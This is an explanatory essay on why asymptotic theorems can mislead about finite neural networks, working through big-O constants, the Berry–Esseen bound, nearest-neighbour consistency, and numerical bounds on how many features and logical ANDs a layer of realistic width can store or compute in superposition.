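# When asymptotic guarantees mislead about finite neural networks

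## What does an asymptotic theorem promise about one finite network?

An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as some quantity grows without limit. For neural networks, that quantity may be the number of neurons in a layer, the amount of training data, the length of the input, or the number of concepts the network must represent. Two fields that bear on AI safety rely heavily on such theorems. Learning theory studies why a network trained on some data does well on new data, and interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. Statements about a limit are usually easier to prove than statements about a network of a given size, and they often reveal patterns that the details would obscure. But every real network has a fixed number of neurons and a fixed training set. Whether an engineer can learn anything about that network from a theorem about the limit depends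 on numbers that the theorem's statement often omits.

### Networks, features and superposition

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes a layer as x → σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a list of numbers b, and then applies a fixed function σ to each number in the result. Training adjusts W and b, the network's weights. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron, and the layer's width, d, is its number of neurons. A common choice for σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and they form a point in d-dimensional space.

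A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the examples of curves and dog heads in image networks, and the difference between singular and plural in language models. They concede that features are hard to define satisfactorily. As a working model, they treat each feature as a direction in activation space, so reading a feature means measuring how far the activations extend along that direction.

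A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Levine's example puts five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, equal to the cosine of the 72° angle between neighbouring directions. Features 1 and 3 are 144° apart and interfere more, lowering the reading for feature 1 to 0.19 when both are active. If all five features are active, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. A ReLU can remove some of this interference. When only feature 2 is active, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes this false reading, but it also lowers every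 true one.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of about this size to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse (seldom active), it stored more than two, despite the interference between them. The researchers thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Mathematicians have since proved theorems about how many features a layer can hold as its width grows, and nearly all of them use notation that needs some care.

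### What big-O notation omits

Knuth (1976), in *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*, set out the definitions that computer scientists now use. For a positive function f:

- g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants C and n₀ such that |g(n)| ≤ C·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀.
- g(n) is Ω(f(n)) if there are positive constants C and n₀ such that g(n) ≥ C·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀.
- g(n) is Θ(f(n)) if there are positive constants C, C′ and n₀ such that C·f(n) ≤ g(n) ≤ C′·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

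A tilde means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. A quantity is Õ(f(n)) if it is O(f(n)·(log n)^j) for some fixed power j. It is Ω̃(f(n)) if it is Ω(f(n)/(log n)^j) for some j, and Θ̃(f(n)) if both hold.

These definitions require C and n₀ to exist but don't limit their size. C, the hidden constant, could be 2 or 10¹⁰⁰. An upper bound can also be very loose. For example, n + 10 is O(n¹⁰⁰), as noted in course notes from the University of Toronto. A Θ statement is more informative because it shows roughly how a quantity scales. If a program's running time is Θ(n³), doubling n should multiply the time by about 8. Even that can fail, according to a footnote in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, because the ratio of the running time to n³ may vary between the lower and upper constants.

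When an asymptotic theorem hides a factor of (log₂ d)⁴, that factor can exceed the main term in a layer of ordinary width d. At a width of 4,096, log₂ d is 12 and its fourth power is 20,736, about five times the width. The factor does not drop below d until d passes 65,536.

The crossover size is the point at which the asymptotically better method actually starts to perform better. If one procedure takes n² steps and another takes 1,000·n·log₂ n, the second is asymptotically better.

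| n | n² | 1,000·n·log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 664,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 133 million |
| 13,747 | 189 million | 189 million |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 billion |

When n is below about 13,700, the procedure with the worse asymptotic rate is faster, by a factor of ten at n = 1,000. Raising the constant from a thousand to a million moves the crossover to about 24.5 million. The base of the logarithm also matters, though O-notation omits it. With the constant at a thousand and natural logarithms, the crossover is at about 9,100.

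An extreme case comes from cryptography. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems, the basis of new encryption standards. Its running time grows far more slowly with one measure of the problem's size than cryptographers had thought possible. But the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of specialists called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimates that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for even the smallest standard settings, vastly more than the older attacks need. The panel calls the scale "galactic", though it also expects the attack to improve. A crossover size applies only to the best version known today, and a better version can change it.

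### Turning a limit into an error bound

The central limit theorem is probably the best-known asymptotic result in statistics. If you add n independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and divide the sum by √n, the distribution of the result approaches the normal curve as n grows, whatever the original distribution was. But the theorem doesn't bound how far the result's distribution is from normal at a particular n, such as 100.

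The Berry–Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, bounds the error of the normal approximation at finite n. If β, the average of |X|³ over the distribution, is finite, then the largest difference between the true cumulative probabilities and those of the normal curve is at most C·β/√n for every n, where C is a constant. With a number in place of C, this is a finite-size guarantee, meaning a bound whose constants are all explicit, so it can be calculated for a particular case.

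It took decades to bring the constant down from Esseen's 7.59 in 1942 to below 0.4748 in Shevtsova's *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* (2011). That paper also proves a variant, 0.33554·(β + 0.415)/√n, which is tighter when β is large. *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality* (2018) credits Shevtsova with the later figure of 0.469.

For a fair coin that pays +1 or −1, β is 1. After 100 tosses, the bound with C = 0.469 is 0.047, close to the true error of 0.040. For a sparse feature that is active once in a thousand inputs, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, β is about 31.6, and Shevtsova's variant gives 1.07 at n = 100. This bound is vacuous, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The normal approximation is in fact poor here, with a true error of 0.53, because the feature never fires in about 90% of samples of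 100 inputs. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, these bounds require 2,200 tosses of the coin and 1.15 million observations of the feature.

Research on the best possible C shows that an asymptotic theorem may apply only at sizes far too large to use. Esseen proved that no C below 0.4097 can work, and mathematicians conjecture that 0.4097 works for every n. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proves this for all n above a threshold N that is the same for every distribution. The paper gives N = 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉, which has about 43 quadrillion digits. This value is not optimized, and the general conjecture is still open for smaller n.

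The same paper quotes a bound, 0.4097·β/√n + 3β²/n, that holds at every n and has the ideal constant in its leading term. Because of the second term, this bound is tighter than the plain one with 0.469 only when n exceeds roughly 2,560·β², which is about 2,600 for the coin and 2.6 million for the sparse feature. Two true theorems can therefore have a crossover size, just as two algorithms can.

### Every distribution converges, at no common speed

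The threshold n₀ can also vary from point to point. For example, xⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows for every x between 0 and 1, excluding 1. Yet 0.9999ⁿ is still about 0.90 at n = 1,000, and for any larger n, some x closer to 1 still gives 0.90. This convergence is pointwise, meaning that each x has its own threshold. It would be uniform if one threshold worked for every x.

Charles Stone's 1977 theorem about the k-nearest-neighbour rule is a famous pointwise result in learning theory. The rule classifies a new item by a majority vote among the k most similar of n labelled examples. Stone proved that it is universally consistent, meaning that for every distribution of the data, its error rate approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve on that distribution. According to *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2020), the theorem requires that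 k and n both go to infinity, that k/n goes to zero, and that the items are points in a finite-dimensional space.

The theorem covers every distribution, but the sample size needed for a given accuracy depends on the distribution, which the person with the data does not know. No uniform version of the theorem exists. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), crediting Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), states that the set of all measurable functions, which includes practically any function one could write down, requires arbitrarily slow rates. For any learning method and any rate of convergence to zero, however slow, there is a distribution for which the method's error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

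A lookup table shows why no sample size can be enough for all distributions. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, each with a label set by a coin toss. A learner trained on 1,000 examples has seen the labels of at most 0.1% of the inputs and can only guess the rest, so its expected error is about 50%. With enough data it will learn this table perfectly, but on a table with a trillion entries, the same amount of data would again leave the expected error at about 50%.

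A theorem can guarantee a rate of convergence if it assumes something about the function, such as smoothness. Stone found the best achievable worst-case rate for such problems in 1982, and *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) uses it as a benchmark for modern nearest-neighbour methods. For a function with smoothness q and D input dimensions, the squared error falls as n^(−2q/(2q+D)). With q = 1 and ten dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data. With a hundred dimensions, it takes 2⁵¹ times as much, about two quadrillion. So a theorem that gives a rate can also be true but useless, though readers can see this from the exponent.

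### Five ways a true theorem can mislead

The theorems in all these examples are correct. Mistakes arise when someone applies them to a particular network, and these mistakes tend to take one of five forms.

1. The constants or logarithms are too large. Suppose a theorem promises that Õ(√m) neurons can handle m features. For a million features √m is 1,000. With two hidden logarithms (base 2) the figure becomes 397,000, still fewer neurons than features. With three it is 7.9 million, and the saving has vanished. All three figures fit the same Õ.

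2. The limit is in the wrong quantity, or in the wrong order. The lattice attack gains its advantage as a quantity called the degree grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that standard schemes fix the degree at 256, 512 or 1,024. Two of the main standards gain strength by raising a different quantity, the rank, and keep the degree at 256, as CIRG explains. Order matters when two quantities grow together. The fraction d/(d + n) tends to 1 if the width d goes to infinity first and to 0 if the amount of data n does, while a network with d = n sits at one half. Stone's conditions on k are of this kind. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, the best possible error is 10%, but a rule that keeps k = 1 while n grows levels off at 18%.

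3. A solution exists, but training does not find it. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + D parameters can fit any labelling of n points in D dimensions. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that comes to only 103,072 parameters. The proof picks the weights by construction. Whether gradient descent, the usual training method of nudging weights step by step to reduce the error, would reach them is a separate matter, and so is the network's behaviour on the next image. Experiments on networks that learn the multiplication tables of finite groups bear this out. Several algorithms solve the task equally well, and the one that a network ends up with varies with its random starting point.

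4. The worst case is not typical, or the typical case hides the worst. In the pentagon, the worst input activates all five features and wipes out every reading. If each feature is active independently 1% of the time, however, then whenever feature 1 is active the other four are silent 96% of the time, and the reading is exact. A worst-case theorem would condemn an arrangement that nearly always works. The reverse error is more dangerous for safety. A typical-case guarantee covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution, and an adversary who can choose the inputs may switch on features 1 and 3 together every time.

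5. An exact premise holds only approximately. Many theorems about recovering features assume that all but a few are exactly zero on any input. Take 10,000 features with ten active at strength 1, and let the others sit at 0.01 instead of zero. The leftovers then add up to 99.9, ten times the total of the ten real signals. Some theorems tolerate such errors and some do not. Levine adds that the classical results also need the sets of active features to be well spread, a premise that network activations violate because features tend to occur together.

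A limit can also be an excellent approximation at sizes that seem far too small. For the fair coin, the error of the normal approximation is asymptotically 1/√(2πn). This formula gives 0.126 at ten tosses, where the exact error is 0.123, and at a hundred tosses it is within a quarter of one per cent of the exact error. The theory of infinitely wide networks has similar successes. But the central limit theorem applies to both the coin and the sparse feature, and at n = 100 its error is 0.04 for the coin and 0.53 for the feature. The theorem does not distinguish the two cases, so the error has to be calculated at the size in question.

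## How many features can a layer of realistic width hold?

Elhage and colleagues, and many papers since, have argued that a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. At realistic widths, though, the theorems behind this claim give anything from 10⁶⁴ features to fewer than one feature per dimension. The number depends on how many features are active at once, how accurately the next layer has to read them, and how it reads them.

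The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists seven quantities called "capacity". Here the word means the number of features a layer can store so that a decoder can recover their values. Computing with stored features is a separate problem, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises constructions for it that reach nearly d² features.

### Random directions are almost perpendicular

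The usual starting point is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. It states that a linear map can send any m points into d dimensions while barely changing the distances between them, provided d is at least a constant times (ln m)/ε², where ε is the permitted distortion. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular vectors gives m almost perpendicular vectors in d dimensions. A short probabilistic argument gives the same result with explicit constants.

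We can build m vectors of dimension d by setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d with a fair coin toss. Every vector has length 1, so the overlap of two vectors (their inner product) is the cosine of the angle between them. This overlap is an average of d independent values of ±1, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d. At a width of d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016.

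Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at every finite d, limits the probability that a given overlap reaches size μ to at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one overlap reaches μ is at most m(m − 1)·exp(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, some set of m vectors must keep every overlap under μ. The largest m that satisfies this condition is about exp(dμ²/4), which is exponential in d.

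For overlaps below 0.1, the random argument guarantees about 28,000 directions at a width of 4,096 and 22 trillion at 12,288, the width of GPT-3. At 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, it guarantees only seven, while the perpendicular axes give 768 directions with no overlap. The random argument starts to guarantee more directions than the axes give at a width of about 3,230.

### Reading features with a linear probe

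Stored features are useful to a network only if later layers can read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims within the common idea that language models store features linearly. Linear representation means that a layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can estimate each value to within a tolerance ε by taking the inner product of the activations with a fixed direction. The next layer's weights also take inner products with the activations, so that layer can read a linearly accessible feature in one step.

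Garg and colleagues study k-sparse inputs, in which at most k features are non-zero. If the decoder can be non-linear, O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder uses ℓ1 minimisation, which picks the list of feature values with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activations. This recovers every k-sparse input exactly.

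Linear probes require more dimensions. Garg and colleagues proved that O(k² log m) dimensions suffice for every k-sparse input, and that Ω((k²/log k)·log(m/k)) are necessary, with constants that depend on ε. The bounds differ by little more than a factor of log k.

The upper bound comes from the random argument. If feature values lie between −1 and 1 and at most k features are active, each active feature adds an error no larger than its overlap with the probe. The total error therefore stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/k.

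The lower bound has to rule out every choice of directions and probes. Garg and colleagues put the response of each probe to each feature into an m × m table. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1 and the others small, yet its rank is at most d, because every feature passes through d dimensions. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a table of such low rank cannot be that close to the identity matrix, so some off-diagonal entries must be large. The same holds for every sizeable subset of the features, and a result from graph theory then implies that 2k different features disturb a single probe. At least k of them push its output in the same direction, so an input that activates those k pushes the error past the tolerance. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the rate of this bound.

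Take d = 4,096, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, which is just enough tolerance to tell a feature at strength 1 from one at 0. All overlaps must stay below 0.05, so dμ²/2 is 5.12 and m(m − 1) must be below e^5.12, or about 167. The largest m that satisfies this is 13. The theorem about exponentially many features therefore guarantees only 13 at this width, although the layer could store 4,096 without superposition by giving each feature its own perpendicular axis. With the same k and ε, the random argument doesn't guarantee more features than perpendicular axes can hold until the width reaches about 15,400.

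The result is very sensitive to the number of active features, k, because the calculation uses its square. The same calculation guarantees room for about 28,000 features when k = 5, but only about 1,200 when k = 6.

The lower bound doesn't show that 13 is close to the true limit. Its constant is unspecified, and the proof only holds when m exceeds 5k³/ε², which is 20,000 features for k = 10 and 2.5 million for k = 50.

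### What a typical input needs

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Fix the active features first, then draw all the directions at random. How likely is it that every reading is accurate to within ε? Without noise, the probability of failure is at most δ whenever

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

This requirement grows with k instead of k² because interference from different features mostly cancels. The sum of k random overlaps has a standard deviation of √(k/d), whereas in the worst case all k overlaps have the same sign. Multiplying a tail bound for one feature by m gives the formula, and solving it for m gives (δ/2)·exp(dε²/(2k)).

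The table sets the two arguments side by side for ε = 0.5, with δ = 0.01 in the typical case.

| Width | Every input, k = 10 | Typical input, k = 10 | Typical input, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2 | 73 | none |
| 4,096 | 13 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 140 |
| 12,288 | 2,165 | 2.6 × 10⁶⁴ | 110 billion |

At a width of 4,096 and k = 10, the certified number of features rises from 13 to nearly 10²⁰ when the guarantee has to cover only a typical input instead of every input. The typical-input number falls as k grows, to 656 million at k = 20, 44,000 at k = 32 and 140 at k = 50. It drops below 4,096, the number of perpendicular axes, at k = 38. The formula certifies more features than there are perpendicular axes only above a width of about 975 for k = 10 and about 5,570 for k = 50.

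All of these are sufficient conditions, so a layer may well hold more features than the formula guarantees. In several cells of the table, perpendicular axes give a higher count. The formula is conservative even for random directions, since replacing Hoeffding's bound with a Gaussian estimate of the same tail raises the 140 to roughly 1,600.

The exponential growth also depends on k staying fixed as the layer widens. If a wider layer has proportionally more features active, say one for every hundred dimensions, the exponent never changes and the formula gives about 1,340 features at any width.

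Accuracy is just as important. With a width of 4,096 and k = 10, tightening the tolerance ε from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the number of features the formula guarantees to zero. The failure rate matters much less. At ε = 0.5, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a billion still leaves nearly 10¹³ features.

Vompa tested the theory on random directions at widths of 64 to 512, with 512 to 4,096 features, 2 to 24 of them active. It ran 40,000 trials per setting and compared the results with the theory only where there were at least 100 failures, so the lowest failure rate it could assess was 0.25%. As failures became rarer, the observed rate converged on the Gaussian estimate. So at these sizes the theory describes random directions well, though the simulations don't test whether trained networks use such directions.

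Like other typical-case guarantees, this one doesn't cover an adversary, who could look for ten features whose overlaps with an eleventh all have the same sign.

### Better arrangements than random ones

Worst-case guarantees look hopeless at a width of 4,096 largely because the proof uses random directions. Mathematicians have known much better arrangements for decades. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) describes one built from Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes. For width d, it has d/2 + 1 sets of perpendicular axes, and any two vectors from different sets overlap by exactly 1/√d. The known constructions require the width to be a power of 4.

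Since 4,096 is 4⁶, a layer of that width has room for 2,049 such sets, or 8,392,704 directions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/64. Ten active features can disturb a reading by at most 10/64, or about 0.16, and the error stays below 0.5 for every input with up to 31 active features. This construction therefore stores 8.4 million features for such inputs, whereas the random argument guaranteed 13 for inputs with ten active.

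It even beats the typical-case formula, which allows only 24 active features for 8.4 million random directions, with a 1% chance of failure. The largest overlap could not be much smaller, because the Welch bound, the lower limit on the largest overlap in a set of vectors, is within 0.03% of 1/64 for this many directions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for any set of unit directions when features are either on or off. For each feature, the test adds up the sizes of its k largest positive overlaps and its k − 1 largest negative ones. If the total is below 1 for all features, a suitable bias followed by a ReLU identifies the active features in every k-sparse input, and otherwise no bias can. The Kerdock directions pass for k = 32 at a width of 4,096. For a million random Gaussian directions at the same width, the paper's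 general theorem guarantees k = 2 and rules out any k above 215, with 90% probability. A finite-size guarantee can therefore be this loose even when its constants are explicit.

The paper's results also contain a crossover between its typical-case and worst-case guarantees. When each feature is active independently at random, the paper guarantees recovery for an average of up to order d/log m active features, against order √d in the worst case. The first rate is asymptotically far better. With the constants filled in for the Kerdock directions and a 1% failure rate, however, the worst-case test gives the stronger guarantee at a width of 4,096, which many current models have. It certifies 32 active features, while the typical-case theorem certifies an average of 13. The two are about equal at a width of 16,384, and at 65,536 the typical-case theorem certifies an average of 263, against 128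 for the worst-case test.

Training may not find arrangements this good. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) tried to estimate how many directions real models can use. The paper sets the overlap a model tolerates at the mean plus two standard deviations of the overlaps between its token embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, this is 0.0645. At that overlap, a standard version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound allows 8.4 directions and a version fitted to simulated random vectors allows 277, both far fewer than the model's 32,000 tokens. Guha then used gradient descent to push vectors apart and fitted a new formula to the results, which gave about 40 million directions.

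This estimate is fragile. The fit used at most 32,000 vectors, so 40 million is an extrapolation by a factor of more than a thousand. A simpler version of the formula in the same paper also fits the simulations closely, but it gives 2.2 billion for the same model.

The Kerdock directions exceed what Guha calls an upper bound. For a largest overlap of 1/64, the fitted formula predicts about 9,500 directions at this width, while the Kerdock construction has 8.4 million. The comparison with random vectors is also uneven, because the bounds limit the largest overlap of any pair, while the embedding measure ignores the most similar pairs. On that measure, 32,000 random vectors would score about 0.031, better than the trained embeddings. Guha warns that the absolute numbers are unreliable and recommends using them only to compare models.

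Overlap between feature directions may be the wrong thing to measure. Garg and colleagues construct features with nearly parallel directions that linear probes can still read. Each probe only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

### A sharp threshold for non-linear decoders

Compressed sensing also has a limit theorem that works well at moderate sizes. When the width, the number of features and the number of active features grow in proportion, ℓ1 minimisation on random directions has a sharp threshold between almost always succeeding and almost always failing. Guo, Liu and Gore (*Emergent Phases of Superposition*, 2026) credit this result to David Donoho and Jared Tanner, and give the scale of the threshold as k log(m/k) dimensions.

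The full theory also gives the threshold's location, with no unknown constant. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 370 active features. Vompa's formula for linear probes allows 26 at the same size, with a 1% failure rate. Donoho and Tanner tested the predicted threshold in *Observed universality of phase transitions in high-dimensional geometry* (2009). In millions of computer-generated problems, recovery broke down very close to the asymptotic prediction, and the gap shrank as the problems grew.

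The next table gives the width that each approach needs to store a million features with ten active and errors below 0.5.

| Decoder and directions | Inputs covered | Width |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation, random directions | typical | about 170 |
| Linear probes, random directions | typical (99%) | 1,529 |
| Linear probes, two Kerdock sets side by side | every | 2,048 |
| Linear probes, random directions | every | 22,105 |

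The first figure is a predicted threshold, and the other three are sufficient widths. In the last row, k² ln m is 1,382, and the constant omitted from big-O notation multiplies it by 16. Better directions cut the width sufficient to cover every input by a factor of about 11, while keeping random directions and covering only typical inputs cuts it by a factor of 14.

A single layer cannot carry out ℓ1 minimisation, which takes many steps. But Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can implement similar iterative decoders across several layers. A language model could therefore pack its features more densely than linear probes can decode.

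Guo and colleagues looked for a threshold in trained networks. They used the same kind of toy model as Elhage and colleagues, but with 10,000 features instead of five. In one set of runs, about 50 features were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest entirely, even though all the features were equally common and important. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width they represented all 10,000.

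The critical width grew roughly as k log(m/k), as the large-size theory predicts. Although these networks read each feature with only a linear step and a ReLU, they followed the rate for non-linear decoders rather than the k² rate. This is possible because training minimised the average squared error, which can be low even when a network misreads rare combinations badly. The theory also predicted the error well, though it slightly overestimated it in the wider networks, by an amount that shrinks as the system grows.

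### How many features are active in a language model?

Nobody has measured k directly in a language model, since counting the active features would require a complete list of the model's features. Researchers approximate it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. According to Guha, sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. But in many of these autoencoders the designer sets k, so its value doesn't measure how many features are active in the model.

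Vompa, for example, set k to 32 for a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, which is 2,560 wide, with a dictionary four times that size. A standard autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but feeding its reconstruction back into the model raised the prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. An autoencoder that finds features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, added only 0.04 to the loss. The 0.1% of variance that the standard autoencoder missed evidently contained information that the model uses, so reproducing 99.9% doesn't show that 32 features are enough.

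For that width and k, the typical-case formula guarantees 110 features, while the dictionary has 10,240. These numbers are compatible because the formula gives only a sufficient condition and assumes random directions and features that may all be at full strength.

Real features vary in strength. Vompa found that the coefficients in the language model fall off steeply, from a few very large ones to many small ones. Interference depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so weak features add little to it, but it can easily hide them. Suppose the strengths are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. At a width of 4,096, the total interference has a standard deviation of only 0.018, about what a single feature of strength 1 would cause. But the tenth feature has a strength of 0.002, so a linear probe would miss it. Subtracting the large features first removes most of the interference, which probably explains why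 that autoencoder did better.

Features also tend to occur together, whereas the theorems for typical inputs assume that the active set is chosen without regard to the directions. In one of Vompa's examples, "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other when both are present. A model could fit more features this way than the formulas for random directions allow. The arrangement works less well for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", where "December" is missing. A test on ordinary text would contain few such cases and could make the arrangement look more reliable than it is.

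The width a layer needs also depends on how often each feature occurs. When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, their networks needed more width to represent them all, and the rarest features appeared last. They also cite an experiment in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that scaled as k log(m/k), the narrow models' loss stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to discarded features.

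*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that a non-linear decoder recovers accurately. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, particularly if the feature is rare or usually appears alongside many stronger ones.

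## How many logical operations can a layer compute on overlapping features?

A network has to combine the features it stores as well as read them. In the standard test case, a layer computes the logical AND of every pair of features. The input is m binary features, at most k of them active (equal to 1). The output for features i and j should be 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. There are m(m − 1)/2 outputs, about 8.4 million for 4,096 features.

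A single ReLU neuron can compute one of these ANDs exactly by adding the two features and subtracting 1. Using one neuron per pair, a layer can compute every AND exactly with about m²/2 neurons, for any k. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough when features are sparse and m is large. Their criterion is that a linear read-off recovers every AND to within a tolerance ε.

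### A random layer that covers each pair many times

In the construction, each of the d neurons reads a random subset of the features, which includes any given feature with probability p = log² m/√d. Each feature in the subset has weight 1 and the neuron's bias is −1, so after the ReLU its output is the number of active features in the subset minus 1, or zero if none are active.

We can read the AND of features i and j by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both. If only i and j are active, each of these neurons outputs 1. If other features are also active, some of the neurons read them too and output more than they should. This average is never too low, so we only need to limit how far it overshoots.

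On average, p²d = log⁴ m neurons read both i and j. Of these, log⁶ m/√d also read a given third feature, and log⁸ m/d read a given third and fourth. The error then depends on whether i and j are active:

- If neither is active, a neuron that reads both gives a false output only if it also reads two active features. The average error is of order k³·log⁴ m/d.
- If at least one is active, a single extra active feature is enough to cause an error, which is of order k²·log² m/√d.

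Hänni and colleagues treat k as a constant and bound both terms by the looser log⁴ m/√d. Setting this bound equal to ε gives a width of order log⁸ m/ε². Using one neuron per pair requires on the order of m² neurons, so the construction needs fewer once m is large enough.

The theorem holds "outside negligible probability" over the random choice of subsets, which means that the chance of failure falls faster than any power of 1/m once m is large enough. The proof doesn't specify how large m must be or give the chance of failure at a particular m.

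### When does it beat one neuron per pair?

As an illustration, not a prediction, this calculation assumes that the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural. At ε = 0.1, the width is then 100·(ln m)⁸. For m = 4,096 features, that is 2.3 billion neurons, compared with 8.4 million if each pair of features had its own neuron. The two widths are equal at about 388,000 features, where both are 75 billion neurons.

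Even there, each neuron in the random construction takes input from about 234 features instead of two. If we count connections instead of neurons, the crossover is at about 720 million features. The construction also cannot be used in a layer of ordinary size, such as a width of 4,096, with more than 2,980 features, because the prescribed probability p would exceed 1.

Much of this required width comes from the loose analysis. With three active features at the crossover, the average error in a reading is at most about 0.0012, about 80 times smaller than the tolerance. Keeping the larger of the two error terms instead of the looser bound reduces the required width to k⁴·log⁴ m/ε². For k = 3, this lowers the crossover to about 11,000 features.

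Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias can do the task without training. The readout for the AND of features i and j adds the outputs of the neurons whose weights on i and j have the same sign and subtracts the rest. If either feature is inactive, the sign of its weight doesn't affect the outputs, so the total is close to zero. If both are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and the total is positive.

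Their theorem gives a width of Ω̃(1/ε²) without constants, but the constants are easy to calculate when at most two features are active. With weights of variance 1, a neuron contributes 0.234 on average when the AND is true, with a standard deviation of about 1. After rescaling, the error in a reading has a standard deviation of 4.3/√d with d neurons. By a normal approximation, about 125,000 neurons are enough to keep all 8.4 million readings within 0.1 of the correct value on every such input, with 99% probability.

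| Width needed for ε = 0.1 | Features at crossover | Neurons at crossover |
|---|---|---|
| log⁸ m/ε², base-2 logarithms | 3.0 million | 4.6 trillion |
| log⁸ m/ε², natural logarithms | 388,000 | 75 billion |
| k⁴·log⁴ m/ε², k = 3 | 11,000 | 61 million |
| Gaussian weights, at most two active | 430 | 92,000 |

The first three rows set the unstated constant to 1, while the last uses calculated constants. So the central claim, that a layer can compute many more ANDs than it has neurons, already holds at moderate sizes when two features are active, and the published rate greatly overstates the width required.

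More active features make the task harder. When exactly ten of the 4,096 features are active, the same calculation for Gaussian weights gives about 2.7 million neurons for a typical input. Covering every input takes about 12 million, which is more than one neuron per pair of features.

Hänni and colleagues warn that if an untrained layer with random weights already makes millions of ANDs readable, then finding a feature with a linear probe is weak evidence that the network uses it. Newgas (2025) trained networks on the same task and notes in *Compressed Computation* that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights.

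### The weights limit how much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds for computing on overlapping features. They count the functions that one architecture must be able to compute when only its weights can change. If it must be able to output a list of q ANDs in any order, there are q! orders, and each needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(q!) bits, which is of order q·log q. They show that the same rate holds for networks that are wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below half.

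If each weight has a fixed number of bits and the weight matrices are square, a network needs width Ω(√(q·log q)) to compute q features. Equivalently, a network of width d can compute at most O(d²/log d) features, although the number it can store can grow exponentially with d.

For error-free networks, the bound has no hidden constant, so we can calculate it for a specific layer. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, enough for about 12 million outputs in arbitrary order, or one for every pair of roughly 4,900 features. At the same width, the guarantee for storage was nearly 10²⁰ features, with ten active on a typical input.

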